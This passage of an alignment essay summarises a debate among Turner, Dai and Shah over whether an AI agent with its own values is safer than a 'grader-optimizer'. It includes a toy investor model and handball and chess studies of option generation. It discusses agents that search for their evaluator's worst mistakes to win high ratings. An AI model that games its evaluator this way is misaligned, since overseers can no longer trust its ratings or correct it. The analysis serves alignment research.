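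The two designs put different demands on the evaluator. Value-child's mother needs good judgement while she is shaping him, whereas evaluation-child keeps testing his mother's judgement for as long as he lives, and gets better at it. Shah answered that a good evaluator would refuse plans that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. He also pointed out that value-child isn't necessarily safe once his mother has finished shaping him, since an agent that modifies its own mind can damage its values by accident.

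By the end of the exchange, Shah and the defender agreed that it isn't obvious which design is better. The defender still preferred an agent with its own values. Shah leaned towards a grader-optimizer for cases where people don't yet know what they want, because an evaluator can favour plans that help them find out, so nobody has to decide between diamonds and sapphires in advance. Turner's proposal still has an advantage, but a smaller one than he claimed. Someone still has to judge well, but they may have to do it for a shorter time and against an agent that isn't trying to trick them.

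### How often people fool themselves

Dai's objection that people already search in this limited way, and still fall for scams and cults, applies here too. Turner had blamed most such cases on deliberate manipulation by other people. Dai agreed that some ideologies were designed to exploit others, but thought many came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. He cited a history of popular delusions and Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose members killed themselves in 1997. Turner partly conceded the point, and added that a religion can also become persuasive without anyone intending it, because the versions that win converts are the ones that spread.

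Dai also worried that an AI system as capable as a human society might have to search as much as the society does. Suppose that one plan in 100 million is an idea dangerous enough to take over the person who thinks of it. Someone who considers three new plans a day for 60 years has less than a 0.1% chance of coming across one. A society of a million such people considers about 1.1 billion plans a year and comes across about 11 dangerous ones. A single agent that did all of this thinking would also come across about 11 a year, and it might have nobody to talk it out of them. Dai suspected that dangerous ideas may also be more common among plans unlike any that people have considered.

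He compared the problem to that of funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. These funders read many proposals, some from people trying to exploit them. Nobody concludes that their work is hopeless, and the funders try to make their evaluation harder to fool. Turner agreed that they should, because the world already contains people who want money and status. But he replied that someone designing a charitable organisation from scratch would be foolish to fill it with members whose only aim was a high rating from the funders.

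The investor can hire people who care about profit, as Turner would advise, but she can't choose the motives of every founder who writes to her, so she also needs some of Dai's defences.

Turner maintained that none of this affected his original point, which was that an agent searching for its evaluator's worst mistakes will do worse than one trying to avoid them. That seems right, but it only compares two agents. Dai was asking whether the better one is safe enough, and the fact that people seldom try to fool themselves doesn't answer that question.

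Dai's preferred remedy was to understand correct reasoning well enough that people and AI systems could safely think any thought and evaluate any plan. Failing that, he hoped for a systematic account of which thoughts and plans are dangerous to consider, or for some indirect way of getting there. Full understanding would improve the evaluator so much that the source of the plans would no longer matter for safety. A systematic account of the dangers would help with the generator, since an agent that knew which kinds of plan were dangerous could avoid thinking of them. Neither seems close, and if someone claimed to have found one, the claim would be hard to check.

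### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of this dispute is about which agents to call grader-optimizers rather than about what those agents do. Turner wrote a short program to show how an agent that values diamonds might plan. It starts with no plan, thinks of five possible changes, and adopts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Shah said this looked to him like an ordinary search for a high score. Turner denied it, but admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line.

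Turner and Dai similarly disagreed over whether someone who rules out most plans and takes the best of the rest is still maximising, only over a smaller set. Turner thought the word "maximising" obscures how people really think. The person will think of the same plans whether or not the word applies.

Shah raised a third case of this kind, using Turner's character Bill, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and doesn't care whether he has any. Bill tries to delude himself, and Shah saw nothing incoherent in that, because a false belief about diamonds is a mistake only by the standard of someone who wants real diamonds.

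The label matters if it predicts behaviour, and Turner suggested one prediction. Suppose someone offers an agent the plan it would rate highest of all possible plans. A grader-optimizer will want it immediately. A person who wants a good life, and knows her judgement is flawed, might be curious about the plan but shouldn't want to carry it out.

There are two factual disagreements. Turner and Dai disagree about how many of the plans a sensible agent would think of are dangerous, and Turner and Shah disagree about how hard it is to give an agent the intended values.

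They also disagree about what the source of the plans contributes. Turner's planning program works like the founder who changes his pitch one feature at a time and keeps the changes that the investor likes. The result can be a good business or a trap, depending on which changes the founder thinks of. Turner expects an agent to think of the kinds of change that its training rewarded. An agent rewarded for diamonds would think of ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high scores would think of studying the evaluator. Shah didn't dispute this, but said that the argument then depends on the training, which Turner's comparison of the two designs had left out.

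### What comes to people's minds first

Psychologists have studied where people's options come from, mostly in sport. An experienced person using the "take the first" heuristic in a familiar situation thinks of a few options, starting with those that fit the situation best, and picks one of the first. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) tested this idea with handball players. Players' earlier options tended to be better than their later ones, and search strategies that produced fewer options led to better choices.

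If people could judge their options perfectly, later ones would do no harm, because people could ignore any that were worse. But suppose a player's first idea is worth 1 on average and his second 0.5, with true values that vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. His errors in judging each idea have a standard deviation of 1. He gets 1.00 on average if he takes his first idea, but only 0.93 if he thinks of both and takes the one with the higher score. He could avoid this loss by treating the order as evidence and choosing the second idea only when it looks much better. He would then get about 1.01, so the second idea is hardly worth the time.

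Later studies connect this to skill. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, followed handball players for two years and recorded their eye movements to examine how skill affects how they search and which options they think of. *When to blink and when to think* reports that, among 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. The experts were also more intuitive than the others, so greater skill may explain much of the difference. A beginner who trusted their first idea as the experts do might well play worse.

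In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) gave chess players of three skill levels tactical positions, which call for short-term calculation, and strategic ones, which call for long-term planning. The players made a fast choice, listed further candidate moves and then picked the best. The researchers expected experts to do well with their first idea in short-term decisions under time pressure, and slightly weaker players to gain from considering more moves in long-term decisions without time pressure. They found that less skilled players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions. The sample was small, and the players didn't differ much in skill.

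These results support Turner's view that good decisions in familiar situations can depend mostly on a good generator. They are much weaker evidence about adversarial options, because a source whose early options are better on average can still produce a rare disaster, and an experiment with a few dozen positions or scenes would probably miss it.

The players also had unusually good feedback. A handball player sees within seconds whether his throw went in, so over the years he comes to think of the throws that score. The investor waits years to learn whether a business succeeded, but she knows at once whether she enjoyed the pitch. If she keeps inviting the kind of founder whose pitches she enjoys, she will steer the generator towards her own weaknesses. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a trap at first, and the share doubles every year. After five years it is about one in 31, and in the V(n)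 model she would then do better not to invest at all.

### What a familiar source leaves out

Even a generator that has learned from real results tends to produce plans like those that worked before. This keeps out many adversarial options, but also the unusual good plans that Dai hoped to find by searching widely.

Suppose the investor can get her proposals from an open call or from people she has worked with for years. The open call has the same mix as in her first example, with one excellent proposal in 200 and one trap in 500. Among her contacts' proposals, one in 1,000 is excellent, but only one in 20,000 is a trap. The other figures are unchanged. The table shows her average result in thousands of dollars.

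| Proposals read | Open call | Old contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 19.1 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | −73.1 | 58.8 |

If she reads 100 proposals or fewer, the open call is slightly better on average but carries a much higher risk of losing everything. Her old contacts are worth far more if she reads widely. Her average result with them peaks at about $70,000, after roughly 2,200 proposals, compared with $19,000 for the open call. So she still has to decide how widely to search after she changes the generator. If her old contacts never sent her an excellent proposal, her average could not exceed the $10,000 that an ordinary proposal earns, however many she read.

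She could instead keep the open call and audit her top choice, as she did earlier. If the audit again catches nine traps in ten, her average result peaks at about $74,000, after roughly 490 proposals. That is slightly more than the peak from her old contacts without an audit, and it takes less than a quarter as many proposals. If she goes back to her old contacts and keeps the audit, the peak rises to about $95,000, but only after about 4,500 proposals, which may be more than they could ever send her.
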